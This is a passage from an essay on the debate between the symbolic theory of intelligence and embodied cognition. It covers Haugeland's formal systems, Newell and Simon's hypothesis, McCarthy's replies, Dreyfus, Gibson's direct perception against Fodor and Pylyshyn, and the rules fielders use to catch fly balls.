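# Embodied cognition and the symbolic theory of intelligence: the debate from Haugeland and Pylyshyn to language models

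## The symbolic theory of intelligence and the claim that minds need bodies

The symbolic theory of intelligence holds that thinking is a kind of computation in which a mind transforms symbols that stand for things, step by step, according to rules. The theory took shape in the 1950s alongside the first general-purpose computers, and it dominated artificial intelligence and much of psychology for about 25 years. Embodied cognition is a family of views that developed in opposition to it, mostly from the 1980s onwards. On these views, thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings, and a science that studies only processes in the head will miss much of what makes people and animals intelligent. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have debated the two positions ever since, and the debate now includes language models, which are neural networks trained to predict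 text.

Zenon Pylyshyn (1937–2022), a Canadian who came to psychology from engineering and later taught at Rutgers University, was among the theory's firmest defenders. He held that minds literally compute over symbols, in the same sense that computers do, and he looked for experimental tests that would show which mental abilities work this way.

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 to 1999 and then at the University of Chicago. According to Wikipedia's *John Haugeland*, Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of artificial intelligence, was almost a second doctoral adviser to him. Haugeland doubted the symbolic theory early on, but he wrote one of the best introductions to it. He eventually argued that mind, body and world are too closely connected to separate.

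### A game of pegs and a game of dominoes

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, traced the symbolic theory back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning", and asked why the theory took three hundred years to catch on. One obstacle was that applying a rule of reason to a thought requires knowing what the thought means. This seems to require someone inside the head who understands the thoughts and applies the rules, and whose own thinking would then need explaining. A chess program avoids this problem, at least for chess. It follows the rules of the game and picks its moves by rules of thumb, and we don't have to suppose there is a little player inside it.

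To explain how a machine can do this, Haugeland starts with formal systems. A formal system is like a game in which players move tokens according to rules. Defining one means specifying its tokens, its starting position and the moves that the rules allow in any position. Chess is a formal system, and so is school algebra, where the tokens are equations and a move is writing down a new equation that the rules permit.

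Such systems have three properties that ordinary life mostly lacks. They are self-contained, so nothing outside the game affects it, and neither do features of the tokens that the rules ignore, such as colour or price. They are perfectly definite, so a peg is either in a hole or not, and no borderline case calls for judgement. They are finitely checkable, meaning that a player can find out whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system with all three properties digital. He remarks that politics and courtship are not digital, because almost anything might turn out to matter in them.

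His example is peg solitaire. The board is a cross with thirty-three holes, and at the start pegs fill all but the centre one. The only legal move is to jump one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. The player tries to finish with a single peg, in the centre.

A different game uses two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. At first every domino is in the start basket except D4, which is in the finish basket, and the player tries to reverse this. Three dominoes form a triad if they share a letter and have consecutive numerals, or share a numeral and have consecutive letters. A move sends each domino in a triad to the opposite basket. It is legal only when the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket.

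Labelling the holes of the solitaire board shows how the two games correspond. The rows are lettered A to G from top to bottom and the columns numbered 1 to 7 from left to right; the short rows, A, B, F and G, have holes only in columns 3, 4 and 5. Each hole then corresponds to a domino, and D4 is the centre. A domino in the start basket represents a peg in its hole, and a domino in the finish basket represents an empty hole. Jumping the peg at D2 over D3 into D4 empties two holes and fills one, just as switching the triad D2, D3, D4 sends two dominoes to the finish basket and brings one back. In the opening position the solitaire player has four possible jumps, one into the centre from each side, and the domino player also has four triads to switch. Since each jump removes one peg, a won game takes thirty-one jumps, and the domino player needs thirty-one switches.

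Haugeland calls this relation formal equivalence. Two systems are formally equivalent when each position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the two starting positions are counterparts, and whenever a player can legally get from one position to another in the first system, a player can legally get between their counterparts in the second. Very little else has to match. The pegs differ only in where they stand, whereas the dominoes have thirty-three different faces and only two places to lie. The game would also be the same if played with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board.

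On this account, a computer is an automatic formal system, a physical device that moves the tokens by itself according to the rules. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that some such devices are universal, meaning that with the right program they can imitate any other machine of the kind he had defined. To be clever, a machine must also choose well among the legal moves. A chess player typically has thirty-odd to choose from, and looking five full moves ahead means about a quadrillion combinations, so a good program needs heuristics, fallible rules of thumb for telling which moves deserve attention. These heuristics are also part of the program, and another machine can run them.

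If thinking is, at some level of description, the working of an automatic formal system, then anything with the same pattern of positions and moves would think the same thoughts, whatever it was made of. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted this in *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), a draft review of Haugeland's later book on the subject, where he called it "inessential" whether the system runs on electronics or neurochemistry.

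The argument depends on its "if", because formal equivalence holds only between digital systems. Haugeland pictures a poker game in which players bet spoonfuls of coloured sand instead of chips, blue for a hundred, red for ten and white for one. With a measuring error of two per cent, the blue sand in a bet of 613 may be off by twelve units, four times what all the white sand is worth. Some of thinking may be more like sand than chips. McCarthy considered hormones whose quantity can tip a decision, and proposed simulating them digitally, which he thought would work unless the processes were too extensive to simulate economically. Haugeland thought that digital simulation succeeds only where a few known variables matter, and that the physiology of a drugged laboratory rat, with billions of potentially relevant interactions, could not be simulated this way. For both men, the question thus depends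 on how much of the body's chemistry is involved in thinking, which the solitaire example doesn't show.

### From form to meaning

Thoughts are about things, unlike the moves in solitaire, and Haugeland uses the idea of a code to explain how meaningless marks could be about things too. In his example, a machine prints strings such as 84-1×5=, which is gibberish if the signs have their usual meanings. Under one code, the string translates to 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9, a false equation, and the machine's other strings also come out false. Under another, it translates to 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the other strings also come out true. Fifteen signs allow more than a trillion codes, most of which produce nonsense, so a code that makes the output consistently true is rare, and there is good reason to think it gives the strings their meaning. The code also supports predictions. If the machine prints 7401, which translates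 to 9 − 6 =, the next mark will be the one for 3.

The theory is attractive because a device that responds only to the shapes of tokens will produce only truths if the starting tokens are true under some interpretation and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called an automatic formal system with such an interpretation a "semantic engine". According to Haugeland, the basic idea of cognitive science is that people are semantic engines too.

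Arithmetic statements only need to be true, but most intelligent talk and action must make sense in other ways too. A reply should be relevant to the question, and a system should draw the obvious conclusions from its beliefs and remove conflicts among them. Its tokens must also connect reliably with its surroundings through transducers, devices that turn light or pressure into tokens and tokens into movement. If a certain token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it is a mistake to interpret it as a report of a flaming giraffe. Haugeland had no precise account of making sense and didn't think anyone else had one. On this view of intelligence, the body supplies tokens and carries out decisions, while the thinking happens in between.

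### Necessary and sufficient

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most quoted statement of the theory in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of symbols, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. They hypothesize that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they mean action of the scope seen in human beings.

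The sufficiency and necessity claims need different evidence. Sufficiency means that any physical symbol system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon's evidence was the progress of programs, such as those for chess, which went from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. For this they pointed to psychology, especially programs modelled on what people said while thinking aloud over problems. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete, but this argument holds only as long as there is no such rival.

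An opponent can attack the necessity claim without attacking the sufficiency claim, and vice versa. A single generally intelligent thing that isn't a symbol system would refute necessity but leave sufficiency untouched. Sufficiency is harder to refute, since a defender can always reply to a failed program that the right organisation hasn't been found yet. Still, Newell and Simon presented the two claims together as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two of its severest critics, recognised that it had turned an old rationalist vision of the mind into an empirical claim with a research programme.

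In 1985 Haugeland gave that programme the name many people now use for it, "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI. He defined it by two claims: that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that this capacity amounts to an internal faculty for automatic symbol manipulation. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he explained that the phrase was apt because the approach had begun to lose ground to neural networks by the mid-1980s. McCarthy objected to the definition. He wrote that artificial intelligence needs only the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, and that how far human intelligence is digital is a matter for psychologists and physiologists. Because he claimed only that computation is sufficient for intelligence, proof that people catch balls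 or read faces without manipulating symbols would not have affected his position, though it would have damaged Pylyshyn's.

Haugeland distinguished two ways of rejecting the theory outright. The "hollow shell" strategy grants that a robot built as a semantic engine might behave as well as one likes, but holds that it still wouldn't understand anything, perhaps because it wouldn't be conscious or care about what it said. The "poor substitute" strategy denies that the robot would ever behave that well. He compared these to two objections to making wine from coal tar, one that the drink wouldn't be wine however it tasted, and the other that it would never taste like wine. Haugeland thought the poor-substitute strategy much more likely to succeed, and most arguments from the body belong with it. They concern what it takes to walk, see, reach, talk and find one's way, so experiments and machines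 can provide evidence for or against them.

### Four claims under one name

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro observes that the symbolic theory has explicit commitments, while embodied cognition allows much more latitude. The term "embodied cognition" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest claim is that body and surroundings influence thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, a 2021 entry by Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding, cites an experiment in which children were better at finding a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces about than when they could only look at them. Philosophers call thinking "embedded" when it relies in this way on the structure of its surroundings. A symbolic theorist can accept all of this, because the input to a computation affects its output. The same holds for some examples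 offered in support of stronger claims. Newen and Gallagher's *4E Cognition* (2026), a survey of the embodied, embedded, enactive and extended approaches, gives the example of horses' eyes. Their two visual fields overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees, against roughly 135 in humans, so horses have good depth perception over a much smaller area. As far as this example goes, the placing of the eyes shapes perception by changing what reaches the brain.

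A far more radical claim is that bodily interaction replaces inner representation. On this view, a creature in constant contact with its surroundings doesn't need a model of them, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on this principle. Some proponents reject computation, symbols and representation altogether, while others reject only rules and symbols and keep some kind of representation. According to Newen and Gallagher, almost all the approaches they survey are compatible with some kind of representation. The usual objection is that interaction can't explain thoughts about things that aren't there to interact with, such as unicorns or what would happen if someone sawed through a tree from the other side. An animal that has learned the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out from these how to get from B to C, also seems to need an internal representation of the layout.

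Some defenders of embodied cognition claim that the body, or even a piece of the world, is part of the thinking system. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* compares this to baking a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both cause the scone to rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. Symbolic theorists think the body affects thinking as the oven affects the scone, while defenders of the claim think the body is part of the thinking system, and perhaps a notebook is too. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook should count as part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for others. Critics reply that this confuses causes with parts, since an axe doesn't become part of the woodcutter who uses it. Shapiro worries that the argument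 fits badly with the rest of embodied cognition. It counts the notebook as memory because it plays the same role as a brain process, whatever it is made of, and the same reasoning made pegs and dominoes interchangeable. If that is why the notebook counts, the particular body a thinker has doesn't matter much.

The remaining claim is that concepts consist partly of bodily experience. In the symbolic theory, the token for a lake is arbitrary, like the word "lake". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed instead that thinking of a lake partly reactivates the brain states that went with seeing, hearing and swimming in lakes. In one experiment often cited in support, people judged whether a pictured object such as a pan was upright or upside down by pressing a button with the left or right index finger. They responded faster when the handle pointed to the side of the responding hand, although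 its direction was irrelevant to the question. Sceptics answer that this may concern only what people associate with pans, just as people may picture a bachelor as young and carefree although the concept is simply that of an unmarried man. Even if Barsalou is right, the bodily ingredient is brain activity, so his proposal requires a thinker to have had bodily experiences but does not obviously require the body to be doing anything at the moment of thought.

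### Three questions

Since the late 1970s, the two sides have argued over particular abilities and machines, including catching fly balls, rotating mental images, a steam engine's governor, robots that navigate offices, and now language models. Because so many claims are called "embodied cognition", it helps to ask the same questions about each case.

1. Does the behaviour need internal representations? A representation here is an inner state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it does.
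2. Must they be symbols combined by rules? A symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and that rules can combine with other tokens by its form alone, as the rules of algebra do with letters.
3. Does the behaviour need a body acting in the world?

If minds do not use representations, they cannot work by manipulating symbols. But using representations does not by itself make a mind a symbol manipulator, since an inner map or a pattern of activity in a neural network may stand for something without being a token in a formal system. Whether minds need bodies is independent of both questions. A robot can have a body and steer it by manipulating symbols, and a chess program has representations but essentially no body.

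The word "need" matters in all three. A machine that does a task without representations shows that the task doesn't need them, but people may still use them for it. Conversely, even if people do the task using symbols or their bodies, something else might be able to do it differently.

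## Skills, moods and relevance: Haugeland's challenge to cognitivism in 1978

Haugeland questioned the symbolic theory some years before he named GOFAI. *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (Haugeland, 1978) defines cognitivism as roughly the view that only internal processes, rational in a very broad sense, can explain intelligent behaviour. The symbolic theory is the most developed version of this view because it specifies what those processes are.

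Haugeland used five of the article's eight sections to show that cognitivism could be rigorous science, even though its explanations look unlike those of physics. Physicists typically explain an event by deriving it from equations, whereas cognitivists explain an ability by dividing it among parts that work together. A chess program can choose good moves, for example, because one part lists the legal moves, another scores the positions they lead to, and another picks the move with the best score. The states of these parts have meanings, such as a pattern of voltages that stands for a threat to the queen, and the explanation makes no sense without those meanings. An engineer can then explain each part by its circuits, but we can understand how the program plays chess without that.

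McCarthy read the article before it came out and had few objections to this part. In *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"*, McCarthy (1977) agreed that psychology needs explanations of this kind but didn't think them revolutionary, since nobody describes digestion or the habits of bees mainly by equations either. He also thought that reduction comes in degrees. Someone who knows statistical mechanics can work out most of thermodynamics from it, but someone who knows all about logic gates may still not know what they need to about computers. In the most extreme case, strings of beads can represent numbers, but an expert on beads may still be puzzled by Fermat's last theorem.

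Haugeland doubted whether this style of explanation covers everything that makes people intelligent. He thought it might not explain skills, moods and understanding.

A skilled driver or chess master acts well without being aware of any reasoning, so a cognitivist must suppose that the reasoning is unconscious and very fast. But the same result may be possible without reasoning. Haugeland drew on research into chess masters' perception and into holograms, which are records of the interference pattern that light from an object makes. An optical device can use a hologram to match a whole scene against a stored one in a single step, without listing the features of either. If people recognised chess positions like this, the input and output would both make sense, but no reasoning would connect them. The hologram only illustrates a possibility. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992)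 admitted that he and his brother had later relied on the same idea and that no one had found anything resembling holograms in the brain.

Moods raise a different problem for cognitivism, because melancholy changes how a person sees everything, including which long-term goals are worth pursuing. It does not seem to work like one more belief, which we could model by adding the sentence "I am melancholy" to the list of what someone believes and drawing the logical consequences. Understanding is a problem because a system of rules might produce a right answer without grasping why it is right.

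### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1978), in a later draft under the same title, wrote that Haugeland had convinced him he had long been a cognitivist. He distinguished competence cognitivism, the view that the output of a mental process is related to its input as a conclusion is to its premises, from performance cognitivism, which adds that the mechanism in the head is itself a process of deduction. McCarthy accepted performance cognitivism for some mental phenomena and competence cognitivism for many more.

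Cognitivists can use this distinction to answer the argument from skills. If the brain produces a result faster than any deduction could, then performance cognitivism is false for that skill, but a competence cognitivist can still describe the result as the one a good deduction would have reached. In the same way, an astronomer can calculate a planet's path from differential equations without supposing that the planet solves them. But anyone who defends only competence cognitivism for a skill has given up Pylyshyn's claim that minds literally compute over symbols, at least for that skill. McCarthy, unlike Pylyshyn, could accept this. He also admitted that even in machines it wasn't clear when a mechanism should count as cognitive, because some kinds of pattern matching are much closer to deduction than others.

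McCarthy called moods the most difficult of Haugeland's challenges. To make the problem as hard as possible, he imagined that a melancholy mood is a high concentration in the blood of a chemical, "melancholine", together with its effects. The problem was then to explain how a chemical could change which goals seem worth pursuing. McCarthy offered some tentative ideas. Melancholine might make sentences from certain sources come into consciousness more often or with greater urgency, and hold back others. It might produce the sentence "I am melancholy", which could then set off learned reactions. Or the mind might have a rule telling it to list things that might go wrong whenever it is melancholy, though McCarthy thought this "subjectively implausible".

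If a mood only changes which sentences come to mind, and all the sentences are true, it is puzzling that a person can reach one conclusion when cheerful and the opposite when melancholy. In ordinary logic, adding true premises never overturns a valid conclusion. McCarthy's solution was a kind of reasoning he called circumscription, in which the reasoner presumes that the facts under consideration mention all the things of a given kind. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a job. In a good mood they think of the salary and the friendly colleagues, presume that the only drawback is a longer commute, and accept. With enough melancholine they also think of the employer's debts and the damp office, and turn the job down. Everything on both lists is true, so any mistake would be in presuming that the list is complete, which people constantly have to do because they rarely have all the facts.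 In notes for the reply, McCarthy (1978) called circumscription a competence explanation for the time being, so he was not asserting that the brain goes through these steps.

This is a good answer to the narrow objection that moods don't behave like beliefs, because here the mood affects what a person thinks about, not what follows from it. However, McCarthy noted that it assumes a retrieval system that is "partly non-logical". Much of the intelligence in the example lies in that system, because a person has to think of the employer's debts, and not the colour of the employer's car, before they can reason about the job.

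The same difficulty returns in McCarthy's conjecture about understanding. He proposed that a person can handle symbolic information either by manipulating it according to learned rules or by translating it into an "internal language", where it can combine freely with everything else the person knows. Only someone who has translated it understands it. A student who has only learned the rules may pass an exam in mechanics and still not see that a loaded cart is harder to stop than an empty one. For McCarthy, the main symptom of not understanding was a failure to draw conclusions that seem obvious to those who do understand. This gives the cognitivist an observable difference between rote learning and understanding, which is more than Haugeland's challenge might have led one to expect. But it doesn't explain how the obvious conclusions come up from among the vast number that free combination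 allows.

### Dreyfus's critique and Pylyshyn's answer

Haugeland's doubts owed much to Hubert Dreyfus, who thanked him in the book that made Dreyfus famous. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus became interested in computers when his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told him that the machines had made the philosophical theories of knowledge he taught obsolete. The RAND Corporation then hired him to assess the work of Newell and Simon, and published his hostile report in 1965 over their objections.

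Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that researchers' optimism rested on four untested assumptions: that the brain works like a digital computer, that the mind follows formal rules, that people can express all knowledge formally, and that the world consists of separate facts that mean the same in every situation. Dreyfus thought neurophysiology had already refuted the first. Against the last, he used one of McCarthy's examples, a formula stating that a person is at home in a given situation, which McCarthy had treated as a physical state. But someone in the back yard is at home without being in the house, and someone who has bought a house but not yet moved the furniture in can stand in its kitchen without being at home.

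Dreyfus connected the failure of these assumptions with the body. When people learn to drive or dance, they begin by following rules slowly and awkwardly, and later the body takes over and they become more flexible than the rules were. Dreyfus didn't think the rules had simply become unconscious. He reasoned similarly about reaching. The back of the neck and a point just below it are close together in space, but we reach them with quite different movements, and we don't seem to calculate which to use. The MIT group programming a mechanical arm did have to calculate, and found the jumps between movements very hard to handle. Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, concluded that recognising patterns is a bodily skill on which all intelligent behaviour depends. He didn't rule out artificial intelligence altogether, since he saw no reason in principle why someone could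 not build an embodied agent out of parts sufficiently like ours, but he doubted that a programmed digital computer could be its mind.

Much of this evidence comes from phenomenology, the careful description of first-person experience. Dreyfus conceded that his alternative was vaguer and less experimental than the theories he attacked. Pylyshyn replied to the book in *Cognition* with an article whose title, *Minds, machines and phenomenology* (1974), points to the main disagreement. In his work on mental images, Pylyshyn held that how thinking seems to us is a poor guide to the process that produces it. On that view, feeling that we reach for our backs without calculating doesn't show that our brains aren't calculating, because we don't feel most of what our brains do. Dreyfus later described the usual objection in similar terms. Critics told him that he might have described how expertise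 feels, but that only symbolic representations could explain how people produce it.

I find it hard to give either side the whole point.

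## Is seeing a computation? Fodor and Pylyshyn against Gibson, and the catching of a fly ball

James Gibson (1904–1979), an American psychologist, also doubted that seeing involves calculation, but for a different reason. He studied the light that reaches a moving animal and argued that it already contains the information the animal needs.

### What the light contains

Most theories of vision start with the image on the retina. The image is flat, and many scenes could have produced it. A small ball nearby and a large one far away, for example, can cast images of the same size. On these theories, the brain has to infer the likely scene from what it has learned about the world. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed something like this in the nineteenth century, and the symbolic theory later treated such inferences as computations.

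Gibson thought the problem came from imagining a motionless eye at a single instant. As animals turn their heads and walk about, the pattern of light changes in ways that depend on the surfaces around them. When someone walks towards a door, the whole pattern spreads outwards from the point they are heading for. When one surface slides behind another, its texture vanishes bit by bit along a line. Gibson emphasized an experiment by George Kaplan, who showed people a random texture and steadily deleted part of it in this way. They reported seeing the edge of a sheet with another surface behind it.

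The spreading pattern also affects our sense of our own movement. In 1973 J. R. Lishman and David Lee had people walk forward across a still floor while the walls and ceiling moved in the same direction, but faster. The walkers felt that they were going backwards, which would normally produce the pattern of light they saw.

Gibson said that such patterns "specify" the layout of the surroundings. He thought they also specify affordances, meaning what things offer a particular animal. A crevice affords shelter to a lizard that fits into it, and a rock affords throwing to a person who can lift it. On his view, animals see these possibilities directly, without having to work them out from shapes and colours. Mace, one of his followers, summarises the theory as the claim that perception of the environment is direct and involves no images or representations. On this theory, perception doesn't involve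 memory either. For Gibson, the brain is only one part of a system for seeing that also includes eyes, a head that turns and a body that moves.

### Shoes, Leonardos and the Pole Star

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, then at MIT, and Pylyshyn replied to Gibson in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They argued that Gibson's theory is empty unless he limits what a perceiver can "pick up" from the light, and that with any sensible limit, perception again requires inference.

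Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't suppose that Gibson would accept answers that clearly explain nothing, but they could find nothing in his book that ruled them out. For example, all shoes, and only shoes, have the property of being a shoe, so a follower of Gibson could say that people see that something is a shoe by picking up that property. The follower could also say that the art critic Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking at it because he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

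One possible limit is to allow only properties that laws of nature connect with the light. Such laws relate a surface's slope and texture to the light it reflects. Edibility is the sort of property Gibson thought we see directly, but there is presumably no law about how edible things as such affect the light, because they have no look in common. If we do see that something is edible, it seems we must infer this from its colour and shape.

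Fodor and Pylyshyn then argued that even seeing the layout of a room requires inference. The light and the layout normally occur together, so we have to separate them to find out which one the eye responds to. People see an object when a hologram reproduces its light without the object being there, and they see nothing when the lamps are off, though the objects are still there. They concluded that the eye detects properties of the light, and that some further process has to get from these to the room. They thought inference was the only candidate anyone had proposed for that process.

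Gibson would have replied that the light already contains information about the room, and that we pick it up. But by "information" he meant only that the light and the room are correlated, and a perceiver can detect one of two correlated things without learning anything about the other. Birds fly into windows even though the same light might be enough to show us the glass. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this difference by saying that we know more about windows.

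They also doubted that the light people actually use always settles what is there. In one experiment on hearing, Richard Warren replaced a speech sound in a recorded word with a cough. Listeners who were played "de-ermine" with a cough in the gap heard the whole word "determine", with a cough in the background. Slowing the tape down reveals that the sound is missing, and Gibson tended to answer such cases by saying that perceivers can usually get a better sample, but that doesn't explain why the listeners heard a "t" the first time.

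Fodor and Pylyshyn made other concessions. They agreed that vision need not start from points of brightness at a single instant. A speedometer measures a rate of change without storing the car's earlier positions, and the eye might register flowing patterns similarly. They also accepted that some visual processing runs automatically, whatever the person believes or wants, an idea Pylyshyn later developed into an account of how vision picks out objects. They still regarded this processing as computation.

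Their other main objection concerns what people see things *as*. Imagine a sailor, lost at sea on a foggy evening, who sees the Pole Star when the sky clears. If he sees it as the Pole Star, he knows which way is north and makes for port. If he takes it for a firefly, or for just some star, he is as lost as before. The star and the light are the same in each case, so the difference must be in the sailor. The symbolic theory explains this difference by how he represents the star.

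Gibson couldn't explain the difference by giving Venus two properties, being the Morning Star and being the Evening Star, and saying that people pick up one or the other. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are the same planet, so whatever is correlated with one is correlated with the other, and correlation can't explain which property somebody picks up.

### A snail, a shark and the laws of nature

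Gibson had died in 1979. Four of his followers, Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace, replied in the same journal in 1981. They said that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking how people come to believe that the man on the horse is the Lone Ranger, whereas Gibson had asked how animals keep their running, grasping and standing adjusted to their surroundings.

Turvey and his colleagues' main example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that has to find plant stems to climb when the tide comes in. They guessed that the snail can climb upright, opaque surfaces that have a certain minimum height and take up a certain width of its view. If one law connects some feature of the light with such surfaces, and another connects such surfaces with being climbable by the snail, then that feature of the light specifies the affordance.

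But a stem is also an obstacle, and the light coming from it is the same whether we describe it as climbable or as in the way. To answer this, the four authors borrowed an argument from the philosopher Fred Dretske. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If all diamonds, and nothing else, were mined in a rock called kimberlite, it would also be true that everything mined there has that refractive index, but this would not be a law. Dretske concluded that laws connect properties, not collections of things. So one feature of the light could be lawfully connected with being climbable, and another with being an obstacle, even if snails always met the two properties together.

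They had one convincing example of such a property of light. An object of width s at distance d fills an angle of roughly s/d. If it approaches at a constant speed v, the angle grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time until the object arrives. An animal that could register this ratio could tell when the object would arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed. Lee had suggested that diving gannets use it to decide when to fold their wings before hitting the water.

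This largely answers the charge of emptiness. Turvey and his colleagues reserved the word "perceive" for cases where a law connects the property with the light, and said that otherwise an animal infers or judges. On this account, we do not perceive shoes as shoes or Leonardos as Leonardos, and whether we perceive things as climbable or edible is a question for experiment.

But their laws are easy to break. They described sharks that find buried flatfish by detecting the fishes' electric fields and then dig them up. When an experimenter buried electrodes that produced a similar field, the sharks dug there too. Turvey and his colleagues denied that the shark misperceives anything, because in its normal surroundings a law links that kind of field to food. The philosopher Luis Favela and a co-author have since argued similarly that illusions stop being a problem for direct perception once we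 look at how a creature and its surroundings interact as a whole. Yet the electrodes separate the field from the food just as the hologram separates the light from the object. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's test, the shark detects the field, and something else has to explain why it expects a meal. If the reply is that the law holds only in the shark's normal surroundings, then the law looks very much like a reliable correlation.

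Gibson's defenders had a weaker answer to the Pole Star example. They accepted that inference exists in mental life but wanted to keep it separate from perception. That is reasonable for snails, but the laws of light still don't explain why the sailor shouts for joy. Gibson had promised a new theory of cognition in general, but the reply defends only a theory of how animals guide their movements.

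They did make one good point against their opponents. A snail can infer that a stem is climbable only if it can already entertain that hypothesis, and they asked where such hypotheses come from. If the hypotheses come from earlier inferences, the same question arises for those inferences. They accused the symbolic theory of assuming intelligence that science could not explain. Fodor had argued elsewhere that the basic concepts are innate, which they thought only shifted the problem to evolution.

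### Where to run for a fly ball

Catching a fly ball is a good test of the smaller theory because it seems to require inference. When the batter hits the ball high, nothing the fielder can see yet marks where it will land. A physicist would find where the ball will land by measuring its speed and direction and working out its path.

To see what else a fielder could do, suppose the ball comes straight towards them, starts at eye level, and meets no air drag. Call its horizontal speed v, its initial upward speed u, and the acceleration due to gravity g. After t seconds it has travelled vt horizontally and is ut − gt²/2 above eye level. It returns to eye level after T = 2u/g seconds. Since u = gT/2, its height above eye level equals (g/2) × t × (T − t).

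Now put the fielder at the landing point, a distance vT from the bat. The horizontal distance between ball and fielder is v(T − t). The tangent of the ball's elevation angle, the angle at which the fielder looks up, is the height divided by this distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, which leaves

tangent = gt/(2v).

The tangent therefore rises at the constant rate g/(2v) for the whole flight. From anywhere else on the line it doesn't. Take a ball that leaves the bat at 20 m/s horizontally and 20 m/s vertically, with g at 9.8 m/s². It stays up for 4.08 seconds and lands about 82 metres away. These are the tangents that fielders standing still at three distances would see:

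| Seconds after the hit | At 70 m | At the landing point, 82 m | At 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 1.590 | 0.735 | 0.530 |

At 82 metres the tangent rises by 0.245 every second. At 90 metres the rise slows from 0.216 in the first second to 0.122 in the third, and the fielder should run in. At 70 metres the rise speeds up, and the fielder should run back, because the ball will pass about ten metres overhead. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* illustrates the rule with an imaginary screen in front of the fielder. The ball's image climbs the screen at a steady speed if the ball will reach the fielder, accelerates if it will go over, and decelerates if it will fall short.

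The fielder only needs to run so that the tangent keeps rising steadily, without working out how far to go. At the end of the flight the ball's height above eye level falls to zero. If the tangent, which is that height divided by the distance, is still above zero, the distance must have fallen to zero too. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so the rule also works with air drag, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. In our example, a fielder who starts at 90 metres and runs in at about 2 m/s sees the tangent rise by 0.222 every second and meets the ball at 82 metres.

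*Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009) credits the physicist Seville Chapman with showing in 1968 that a catcher can reach the landing spot by "zeroing out" the ball's optical acceleration. It reports that various later studies supported the idea but left out the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving. A fielder who starts from rest, slightly late, cannot keep the optical acceleration at exactly zero from the beginning and has to correct it on the way.

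On this account the fielder never represents the landing point. Something inside the fielder must respond to whether the ball's image is speeding up or slowing down, and we could call that a representation of the image's acceleration. But it isn't a model of the ball's flight, and, like a steam engine's governor, it needs no plan. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked how anyone gets from the light reaching the eye to knowledge of the layout of the surroundings without inference. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule reaches the ball without knowing where it will land.

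### Sideways running and an impossible ball

Chapman's rule only tells a fielder when to run forwards or back, but most balls don't come straight at the fielder. In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a different rule in *Science*, partly because people are poor at judging acceleration. They suggested that fielders run so that the ball's image travels along a straight line, which requires them to judge the shape of its path rather than its timing. To do this, the fielder keeps the ratio between the tangents of the image's vertical and sideways angles constant. When a ball is hit straight at the fielder, however, its image doesn't move sideways, so the ratio gives no guidance.

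*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) uses the fly ball to show what a strong form of embodied cognition should look like. Its main point is that both rules make the fielder's running part of the solution. The fielder moves in a particular way relative to the ball's present motion, without predicting anything.

Some researchers continued to think that fielders predict where the ball will land. Postma, den Otter and Zaal, in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (2014), describe the view of Chodosh and colleagues, who argued that a great fielder like Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out where it is going, runs there at top speed and waits.

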